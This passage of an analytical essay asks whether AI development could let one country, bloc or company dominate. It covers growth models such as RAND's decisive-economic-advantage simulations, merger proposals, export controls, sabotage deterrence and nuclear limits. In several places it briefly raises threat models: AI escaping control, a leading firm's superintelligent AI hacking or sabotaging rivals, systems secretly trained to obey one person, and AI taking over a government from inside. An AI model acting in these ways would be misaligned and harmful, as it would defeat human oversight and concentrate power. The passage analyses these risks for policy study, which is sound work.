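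He thinks the AI leader might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 percent of the total, and the same increase would give China two thirds. This comparison is weak evidence. Britain's rise took four centuries, much of that time before the steam engine, and it ended at 8 percent. Eightfold relative growth is also easier from a small share than from a quarter of the world economy, because a leader that large soon runs out of foreign markets and materials.

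A coalition could start with a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25 percent, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Together they produce 50.5 percent, so the coalition would lose its majority if even Australia left. Until AI raised the members' share, each of the six could therefore veto the plan, and influence would be spread much more widely than if a single country dominated.

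The leading economy also need not be the leader in AI. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that a country could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. Davidson similarly thinks China's chances would improve if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

No country makes everything it needs, and chips are the clearest case. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Their relative sizes would stay the same, so a country with more than half of world output would still be on course to outgrow the others. It could use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms, or separate its economy gradually. Once output doubles every year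 or faster, a temporary loss might seem small compared with permanent dominance.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that losing trade would reduce every country's output by the same proportion. Suppose the United States has 60 percent of world output when trade stops, and its output falls to a quarter of its previous level while everyone else's falls to half. It would then have about 43 percent of the remaining output and would be on course to lose. A country that depended on a few foreign suppliers would have to replace them before trade stopped, and its rivals would see it doing so.

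### How much others can copy

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader fairly convincing. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States for long periods because they could adopt existing technology. The leading country can try to keep a research method secret, but it can hardly stop foreigners from buying a robot or a phone and taking it apart.

American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology themselves. After AGI, the United States would have abundant AI labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would still be elsewhere. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build advanced robots in Germany with the machines they already have, and both sides gain a great deal. If those robots build more robots, the next generation will be built in Germany too.

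How the two countries divide the gains depends on how many AI companies there are. A single American company could charge a monopoly price, keep most of the profit, and refuse to help German firms copy what it had developed. If several companies competed for the same customers, German firms could use one company's offer to get better terms from another, and so keep most of the gains. Five competing developers would therefore make it harder for one country to dominate, even if all five were in that country.

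To block copying, the US government would have to forbid sales that both parties wanted. Each sale makes the American seller richer, but the rest of the world also learns something from it, and the seller has no reason to take that into account. A ban would make Americans poorer for a time and might lead customers to buy from Chinese companies instead. It would also exclude friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely to come from a group of allies that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries, perhaps by extending today's export controls on AI chips. It might also come from a small group that had seized power in the United States and could use obedient AI systems to enforce its trade policy.

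A coalition that outgrew the rest of the world would set a precedent that could be turned against its own members. If 100 people had equal shares of the world economy, any 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same, and this could continue until only two people were left, neither of whom could outgrow the other. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. Davidson has two good replies. A coalition that shares an ideology may have no internal division to split along, and a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

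Overall, he thinks the leading country, or a bloc around it, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether anyone would make that effort.

### From a temporary lead to a lasting one

Even if the effort succeeds, the lead might not last. If the leader produces 90 percent of world output because its technology is 14 years ahead, it will lose that advantage when it runs out of things to invent and the others catch up. A software lead disappears in the same way once both developers reach the limits of what software can do.

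Like MacAskill, Davidson answers that the leader could first seize unclaimed resources in space, above all the sunlight that misses Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the solar system. If it could take nearly everything, it would become dominant. If each country took a share in proportion to its economy, space settlement would not make any country dominant, but a country that already had 90 percent of world output would keep that share after losing its technological lead. Space settlement is therefore important to the claim that an economic lead could be permanent, and the lead would have to last until large-scale settlement was possible.

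A country with an economic lead would still have to turn it into control over other countries. Forethought's podcast suggests that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. That is plausible only if the extra output comes from better technology rather than, for example, a larger population. Nuclear weapons also protect much poorer countries, such as North Korea. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't dictate to Russia.

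### One company against the rest of the world

In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. Once AI did most of the world's intellectual labour, the company would control almost all of that labour for a while.

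The company would still need factories, robots and power stations. The world's stock of productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of its own, roughly what the whole AI industry spends on chips and data centres in a year, and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake the rest of the world by then, the company would need its robots and factories to double their own number about once a month.

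| Time for the company's capital to double | Its capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |

Davidson's own estimate of the doubling time just after AGI is about a year, so he originally thought the company would probably fail. He later decided that the relevant period starts at the end of a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better than the first AGI. This made success more plausible to him, but he would still bet against it. A company does have one advantage over a country, which is that its managers can simply decline any sale that would help others catch up.

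Kokotajlo, who had argued years earlier that a small lead could become decisive, was more confident when he discussed the essay with Davidson. He thinks a single company could outgrow everyone else through trade. It would sell software, drugs and entertainment to pay for raw materials and labour, and use those to build an industry of robots that could reproduce without outside help. It would keep its best technology and sell the second best. Once the robot industry was large enough, the company would no longer need money.

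Kokotajlo doesn't think rivals could keep up by copying the leader, because he expects copying to stay at human speed. If the leader made progress 100 times as fast as usual, its new machines would be obsolete before rivals could copy them. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world this way if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. He was assuming that other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, either from a follower or because the leader's own companies sold it to them, while Kokotajlo was imagining that only the leader had superintelligent AI. Davidson accepted that AI six months behind might be of little use during a very fast takeoff. But if software progress then stalled and the build-up of industry took many more years, the followers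 would have equally good AI for most of the build-up.

Davidson also doubted that established companies would cooperate cheaply. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any new chip-making machine, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI might hack ASML, buy it, win over its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson thought hackers couldn't reach the company's most valuable knowledge, which was in people's heads and on machines with no internet connection, and that replacing ASML would take many months even with its suppliers' help. He considered sabotage Kokotajlo's best argument, because if the leader could use it to stop anyone else from building superintelligent AI for years, ASML would have nobody else to sell to.

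The dispute is therefore largely about how long one company would be the only one with the best AI. At Kokotajlo's pace of 100 times normal, even a one-month lead would equal about eight years of ordinary progress. But if OpenAI and Anthropic stayed as close as they were in the summer of 2026, suppliers would soon have two customers to choose from, and neither company could outgrow the rest of the world unless it stopped or absorbed the other.

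### RAND's model of two blocs

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma, puts many of these forces into equations. A leader has a decisive economic advantage (DEA) when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until no policy realistically available to the follower can restore the balance in time. The direction of change matters more than the size of the lead, so a leader only 5 percent ahead can have a DEA if its lead is bound to grow, while one three times as rich as its rival has none if the gap is closing. RAND stresses that a DEA might still end, and that being richer doesn't by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

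The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more equipment the leader has for running AI. All three are logarithmic, so a gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10 percent and a gap of 4.6 is a hundredfold lead.

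Each gap affects the others. Wider use of AI produces experience and data that improve the technology, better technology encourages wider use, and higher income pays for more hardware. Working against this, each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies, buys and builds. Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap. With ample hardware, and after any initial head start has ended, the model says:

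- yearly change in *x* = *βz* − *d*₁*x*
- yearly change in *z* = *ρx* − *d*₂*z*

Here *β* is the strength of learning from use, *ρ* is how strongly better technology increases use, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would shrink if left alone. If the technology gap settles where learning from use offsets its shrinkage, it equals *β*/*d*₁ times the deployment gap. The deployment gap then grows if *ρ* × *β*/*d*₁ is greater than *d*₂. The leader therefore pulls away if *βρ* is greater than *d*₁*d*₂, even though each gap would close on its own.

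The lead grows when the product of the two feedbacks, *β* and *ρ*, is greater than the product of the rates at which the two gaps decay. In what RAND calls a development flywheel, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and both decay rates are 0.2 a year. The products are 0.81 for the feedbacks and 0.04 for the decay rates, so the lead grows. In the "scaling wall" case, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and both decay rates are 0.25. The products are 0.005 for the feedbacks and 0.0625 for the decay rates, so the follower catches up.

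When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its chips can run, so it needs extra income to pay for more chips before it can use more AI. The leader then pulls away if *βμ* is greater than *d*₁(*d*₃ − *μ*), where *μ* is the share of an income gap that turns into hardware growth each year and *d*₃ is the rate at which the hardware gap shrinks. In the flywheel case, *μ* is 0.1 and *d*₃ is 0.2, so *βμ* is 0.09 and *d*₁(*d*₃ − *μ*) is 0.02. The lead still grows, but much more slowly than it would without the hardware limit.

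The next table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, calculated from these equations. The leader starts with gaps of 0.1 in technology, deployment and hardware, and other investment is assumed to adjust immediately.

| Year | Flywheel, ample hardware | Flywheel, scarce hardware | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
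| 4 | 27 | 1.62 | 1.10 |

With scarce hardware, the flywheel needs more than 18 years to produce a hundredfold gap. With ample hardware it needs four and a half.

A shortage of chips can even stop the leader from pulling further ahead. RAND's "stable gap" case has *β* at 0.2, *ρ* at 0.4 and decay rates of 0.15. With ample hardware the lead would grow, because 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. But RAND sets *μ* at 0.05 in this case, so when hardware is scarce the lead slowly shrinks, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. Slow investment in ordinary capital has a weaker effect. When chips are plentiful, it delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop it.

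### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. It varied how long the leader's head start lasted and whether investment responded quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The follower caught up in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, and in 39 to 62 percent of them the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

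| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A leader with a hundred times the follower's income could put a tenth of it into hardware and would be spending ten times the follower's entire income every year. The remaining runs, between 16 and 38 percent depending on the row, also counted as divergence, but in these the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years, so the follower would still be a serious competitor.

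A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. The feedbacks determined whether the lead grew, and the head start affected how much it had grown by year 20.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included self-reinforcing AI progress, in which a technology gap widens without help from deployment or income. These runs took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. Another 80 runs reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. The flywheel was usually limited by a hardware shortage as deployment grew, and further progress then depended on reinvestment.

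RAND then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it acted when the leader was already five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips, infrastructure and research together. Another, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold, from its weakest version to its strongest.

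| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3–12% | 30–93% |
| Ecosystem containment | under 1% | 10–19% |

Acting earlier helped. Strong denial worked about a quarter of the time against self-reinforcing progress if the follower began early enough. The high success rates in the last column come from only about 80 runs. They also depend on the assumption that a country with a fifth of the leader's income can cut off the leader's hardware, which it could do only if it or its allies controlled something essential. China's control of gallium is one example. But the United States and its allies control most of the other bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, so a Chinese leader would be easier to cut off than an American one.

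### How much the results depend on the ranges

RAND drew the technology feedback evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50. A negative value means that a technology gap shrinks by itself, and a positive value means that it grows. In RAND's equations, a positive value always makes the lead grow, because no other factor can fully offset it within the chosen ranges. Five eighths of the feedback range is positive, so about 62 percent of the runs were bound to diverge before the simulation began. In more than half of the remaining runs, the follower caught up.

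RAND's upper limit of 0.50 assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. Efficiency that doubles every six months grows at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, so a fourfold speedup adds three times that rate. Multiplying the extra progress by the two fractions gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which RAND rounds down. The assumption that a quarter of the gain survives copying largely determines the answer. If only a twentieth survived, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and a quarter of the draws would be positive instead of five eighths.

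RAND's results are more useful when split by whether technology feedback was positive. About 78 percent of the runs with positive feedback reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who puts the chance of positive feedback at only 20 percent would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20 percent of the time, not the 51 percent found across all of RAND's runs. The chance of a DEA depends mostly on whether AI progress feeds on itself, which the simulations take as an input.

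The model also keeps every feedback constant for 20 years. With technology feedback of 0.5, a technological lead of 1 percent grows on its own to more than fourfold after ten years and to a 96-digit multiple after 20. No real technology could produce such a gap, and a software explosion would run into limits long before then. RAND notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the lead would settle at a large but finite size. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether a small lead would start to grow than for predicting how large it would become.

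Other assumptions affect the result in different directions. RAND's blocs don't trade goods with each other, so the model leaves out the German factories that Davidson worried about, except as far as the decay rates account for them. It also leaves out alliances. On the other hand, RAND assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every task and that it does what its owners want, which makes rapid growth easier. RAND acknowledges that no historical evidence supports the ranges for *β* and *ρ*, which run from zero to one. A value of 0.9 means that a 10 percent lead in deployment adds about nine percentage points to the technology gap each year, which seems very high for the AI industry of 2026, where followers learn so much from the leaders.

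### From two blocs to several companies

The same loop could operate inside a company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how more capable AI raises output, which can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Higher output pays for more computing power and generates more data, and both make the AI more capable. A developer with a slightly better model might win more customers, buy more chips with the money, and use them to build an even better model.

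Companies can break this loop more easily than countries. A country that falls behind must fund most of its investment from its own income, whereas a developer can raise money from investors who expect it to recover, or from a parent company with other profits. The leading developer's engineers can also move to a competitor, and its customers can switch to a better model within days. These differences would probably make a lead between companies shrink faster than a lead between countries. They would matter less if investors came to believe that only the leader could win, because followers would then lose outside funding when they needed it.

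RAND's model can't show how many companies would remain. It starts with two blocs, so it has no newcomers, mergers or third party that could join the weaker side. If the leading bloc is the United States, a DEA would mean that China had fallen behind, but the bloc might still contain one AI company or ten.

Applying the equations to each pair of companies shows roughly the order in which they might drop out. Suppose the flywheel operates with ample hardware, and a leader's income is 2 percent above the runner-up's and 22 percent above a third company's, with each lead split evenly between technology and deployment. After four years the leader would have 27 times the third company's income, but only about 39 percent more than the runner-up's. In this example, economic feedback eliminates the third company long before the runner-up. The runner-up would have several years to copy the leader,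 raise more money or find an ally, and if permanent outcomes became possible during that time, two companies would still matter.

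## Would governments merge, block or add projects?

A government can change the number of AI developers much faster than rising costs or economic feedback can. It could combine several companies into one project, cut off a foreign developer's chips, or pay for a laboratory that private investors wouldn't fund. Most published plans would leave fewer frontier developers. But some would also let more governments stop or redirect the remaining developers, so the number of actors that matter might fall much less, or even rise.

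### One Western project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies build frontier AI together. The partnership would follow the example of the F-35 fighter, which a private company builds for several allied governments under American leadership. It would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a data centre and train one frontier model as a trial. If the trial went well, the members would pay for a larger data centre every year or two and eventually bring in the remaining projects. Companies could still train their own models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first or exclusively. Belfield expects the field to go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

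That count leaves out China, which Belfield would exclude because of the risk of spying. It is also a poor guide to who would make the decisions, since he expects the American government to make them and only consult the others. But companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan dominate the manufacture of AI chips, and their governments could withdraw from a project they disliked. So even if there were only one developer, several governments behind it could matter.

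Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. The heads of today's AI companies would become contractors. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. All nine would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If each could use them alone, any one of nine governments could stop the only developer.

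Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that such an arrangement should be temporary, in case the first AGI project turns into something like a world government. The Intelsat plan would require a new agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The main argument for merging is that it would reduce racing. Western companies would no longer have a reason to neglect safety in order to beat one another, and their combined chips might give them a larger lead over China, which they could use for a pause. On the figures given earlier, the five leading American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI did alone. With a catch-up efficiency of 10 and budgets that grow fourfold a year, that would add about four months to the lead. But if China responded by merging four equal developers of its own, it would gain about four and a half months, which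 would cancel the American gain.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the benefits of a single project are doubtful, partly because China would try harder to steal from it, even though it would be easier to guard than several. Its main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had secretly trained those systems to obey him. Lawmakers could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but a project that became powerful enough might ignore them more easily than it could ignore a rival company. The essay concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", though this is very uncertain, and that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

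Forethought disagrees with people who think a merger is inevitable, partly because a government can control AI through defence contracts without owning or combining the developers. Belfield considers nationalisation unlikely because the companies would cost trillions of dollars to buy and would fight a seizure in court. A merger seems most likely if American leaders believe that superintelligence is only a year or two away, since they might then accept costs and legal fights that they would avoid today.

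### Export controls

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China but allows some under licence, including Nvidia's H200. These controls can't easily remove a developer from the field. On the same catch-up figures, cutting a follower from a tenth of the leader's chips to a hundredth would delay it by only another seven and a half months. The follower would still arrive if takeoff lasted ten years, but the same delay could eliminate it if takeoff lasted only a few months.

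Belfield would extend the controls to every country that lacks a certified system for regulating frontier AI. He compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear materials. Each type of equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. This would probably do more to prevent new national projects than to stop those in China, which already has chips, engineers and a government determined to replace foreign suppliers.

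### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that couldn't keep up might try to hold the leader back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this threat already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence, the AI could escape control and threaten everyone, or stay under control and put China at America's mercy. Either way, China would have a reason to wreck the programme before it finished, and the United States would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese one.

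The attacks could escalate step by step:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data, or quietly make the training run go badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defence would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the attacker could sabotage it during construction. Leaders who expected all this would not try for a monopoly. To keep the standoff stable, rivals would tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistook a chatbot service for an attempt at world domination.

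If the scheme works, the number of relevant actors can't fall to one. It might rise well above the number of developers, because any state with good hackers or long-range missiles could block a project. Russia, for example, has no developer near the frontier but could still do a lot of damage. A successful attack on the leader would also give the developers behind it time to catch up.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems relevant to this scheme. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI often look identical, so an inspector would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, which may be wrong, so a government could attack a harmless project or overlook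 a dangerous one. He adds that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening revenge, because the victim may not know who carried them out.

Timing may be an even greater weakness. A software intelligence explosion could take place in existing data centres within a few months, without anything new for satellites to photograph. A saboteur would have to learn about it, persuade a head of government to act, and succeed before the leading developer pulled away. A missile strike, the most visible attack, would also hit the territory of a nuclear-armed country, so the leading developer might doubt that anyone would dare to launch one. The threat of sabotage is therefore a more convincing deterrent to a huge state project that takes years to build than to a company that automates its own research.

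### Nuclear weapons as a limit

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons might prevent domination even if sabotage failed. They argued that a country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack can refuse demands that threaten its territory or government, however good the other side's AI is. To remove that protection, the other side would have to destroy all of the country's weapons at once, cut the links between its commanders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the country launched.

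Each of these requires near-perfect success, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If AI gave the attacker a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, the attacker would find all ten only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would still miss at least one about 10 percent of the time. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, and the defender can respond with cheap measures such as decoys or faster missile trucks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon also doubts that AGI could ever make a first strike reliable against a well-prepared opponent.

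Winter-Levy's main reservation is that AI could improve faster than other countries could adapt their forces, which might leave them vulnerable for a time. They might not know they were vulnerable, because an AI that analysed existing satellite images and intercepted messages would leave no visible trace. But he expects armies to adopt new technology slowly, especially when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

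Nuclear weapons would therefore probably stop a leading AI state from imposing a constitution on its nuclear-armed rivals, except perhaps in a very fast takeoff. They would do less against other routes to dominance, because a threat of nuclear war is believable when a country faces invasion but much less so when a rival's economy grows too quickly or its probes claim the asteroids. Nuclear weapons also offer no protection against a company or an AI system that takes over a nuclear-armed government from inside.

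### State-funded developers

Governments can also add developers by paying for national models, but the sums are usually too small to compete at the frontier. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost £585 million, less than a fiftieth of the price of a one-gigawatt AI campus. Belfield reported in 2024 that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Even if none of that went to staff, it would pay for between a third and a half of such a campus each year.

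A group of countries could do better. Belfield imagines a project without the United States that combines Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. It could slow an American project by keeping these resources for itself. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and Belfield thinks they would much rather join an American project than compete with one. Threatening to build a rival may therefore help these countries more than building one, because the threat could win them a vote.

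National models could matter more for lock-in within one country, because a government doesn't need the best AI to enforce its laws at home. Public money could give many governments AI capable of this without adding a frontier developer.

Regulation could keep more developers close to the leader for less money. Forethought's essay on a single Western project suggests requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so buyers would never be much more than a year behind. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same rule would keep them within about five weeks. But the government would have to enforce this rule just when the leader was becoming most powerful.

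### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to slow down could maintain or increase the number of developers by giving those behind time to catch up. Kokotajlo described the most ambitious slowdown plan to Lawfare in August 2026. In his group's scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. He ranks concentration of power second among the dangers the delay is meant to reduce, after loss of control over AI.

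In Epoch AI's July 2026 ranking, the ninth-place developer is about eleven months behind the first. If a treaty made the leaders stop at an agreed level for ten years, all nine developers could reach that level, along with many newcomers. But inspectors would have to check each newcomer, and one cheater could ruin the agreement. Governments might therefore license a few developers and forbid the rest, so the treaty could end up reducing the number of competitors.

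A short pause would change much less. One proposal in Forethought's series on international AI projects would have the United States stop frontier development for a month once AI passed a set level, while countries met to draft treaties. The pause could reduce a seven-month Chinese lag to six months. It wouldn't change the order of the American companies, because all of them would stop.

The agreements that governments and companies reached in 2026 don't limit the pace of AI development. In September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). NDTV Profit reported that the accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

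The same month, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise an exchange of views and don't mention limits on training. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

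Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and he was due to meet Xi again in Miami in December. By the end of November, the export controls were the only measure described here that had legal force. The dialogue has so far not changed how many developers are likely to reach the frontier together, but it could still matter later, since a hotline and shared tests would make a real limit easier to negotiate and check.

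### How long the nuclear monopoly lasted

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of one government having a decisive technology to itself. The next table shows how many states have built nuclear weapons. Some dates are approximate because Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and other states built theirs in secret.

| Year | Event | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests a bomb | 1 |
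| 1949 | The Soviet Union | 2 |
| 1952 | Britain | 3 |
| 1960 | France | 4 |
| 1964 | China | 5 |
| about 1967 | Israel | 6 |
| 1974 | India | 7 |
| 1980s | South Africa and Pakistan | 9 |
| about 1990 | South Africa dismantles its weapons | 8 |
| 2006 | North Korea | 9 |

The US monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. There were two nuclear powers five years after the first bomb, five after 20 years and nine after 80. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Treaties, alliances and pressure on countries that might build the bomb helped keep the number far lower. If AI followed the same pattern, a lone leader would soon have rivals, but governments could limit the number of developers to a handful for decades.

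The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, though some people urged it to. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive attack. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't want to start another war and thought the public wouldn't tolerate a preventive attack. They also had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. A leader with superintelligence might have more options, including ways to disable a rival's project without killing anyone.

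The comparison with the atomic bomb is weakest on speed. An AI might help its owner design the next one, which a bomb can't do. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a four-year monopoly would allow as much progress as 40 years at the old pace. An AI system four years out of date might also be useless against the newest, whereas old bombs still deter attack. Even a permanent monopoly on the bomb wouldn't have given the United States a loyal police force in every country, so the nuclear case can't show what a leader with that power would do.

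AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that the leading developers are closer together, which makes a monopoly look less likely. The United States was four years ahead of everyone else when its nuclear monopoly began, while the two leading AI developers were less than a month apart in July 2026. But both developers were American, so the US government could take control of both.

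## How well does today's count predict the later one?

In 2017 the three largest projects that set out to build AGI were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic programme based in Switzerland. In mid-2026 the three leaders were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns DeepMind. Anthropic didn't exist in 2017. A forecast based on the 2017 field would have been right about the number of leaders and about two of the three names.

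### The leaders since 2017

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) searched papers, conference proceedings and websites for every project working on AGI and found 45. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72, the largest of which had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies by their research, inventions and the size of their training runs.

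| Period | Organisations at the top | Measure | Still leading in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DeepMind, Human Brain Project, OpenAI | Size of project | DeepMind (as part of Google), OpenAI |
| 2020 | Blue Brain, DeepMind, Human Brain Project, OpenAI | Size of project | DeepMind (as part of Google), OpenAI |
| 2022–23 | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Research and training runs | Google, OpenAI |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Best models and access to chips | |

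The number of leading developers has hardly changed, but this may be partly coincidence, because each list uses a different measure. Both academic projects tried to simulate brains, and neither produced an AI system that could compete with the companies' systems. Staff size was a poor predictor of future leadership when the staff were working on the wrong method.

The 2020 survey concluded that the field had changed little since 2017. Most of its data was gathered between June and September 2020. OpenAI had released GPT-3 that June, which showed how much a language model could improve just by being larger. Counting projects and their staff could not show how important this advance was.

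Training runs were a better predictor. According to Cottier and colleagues, Google's largest announced run grew about ten million-fold in 11 years, while OpenAI's grew about a million-fold in six. That is roughly fourfold a year for Google and tenfold for OpenAI, which held the record by 2023. Anthropic started in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees, and two years later its Claude 2 had the third-largest known training run, with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Meta trailed the leader throughout, with the smallest gap, sixfold, in May 2022. Leading Chinese companies had much less influence on research than American ones, and they were still behind in 2026.

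### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about the number of developers are hard to judge because few give a date. The monopoly that Korinek and Vipra warned of in 2023 hasn't formed, but it still might by 2035. A Google engineer made the opposite forecast in a leaked memo of May 2023, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over free open models. Three years later, both companies were still ahead of every open model.

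The memo did better as a forecast of what customers would use. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies, in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the AI output that businesses used, up from 23 percent a year earlier. The companies expected that share to reach 41 percent within another year. So far, use has spread to many developers, while only about five can pay for a frontier model. A forecaster who predicted either "concentration" or "commoditisation" could therefore claim to have been right, unless they had specified whether they meant the use of models or the ability to pay for a frontier one.

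New forecasts disagree in much the same way. Bloomberg Opinion expects power to move to Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon, which can profit whichever model a customer chooses. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Both may be right about the industry, but neither estimates how many actors could fix a permanent outcome.

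### A different kind of actor

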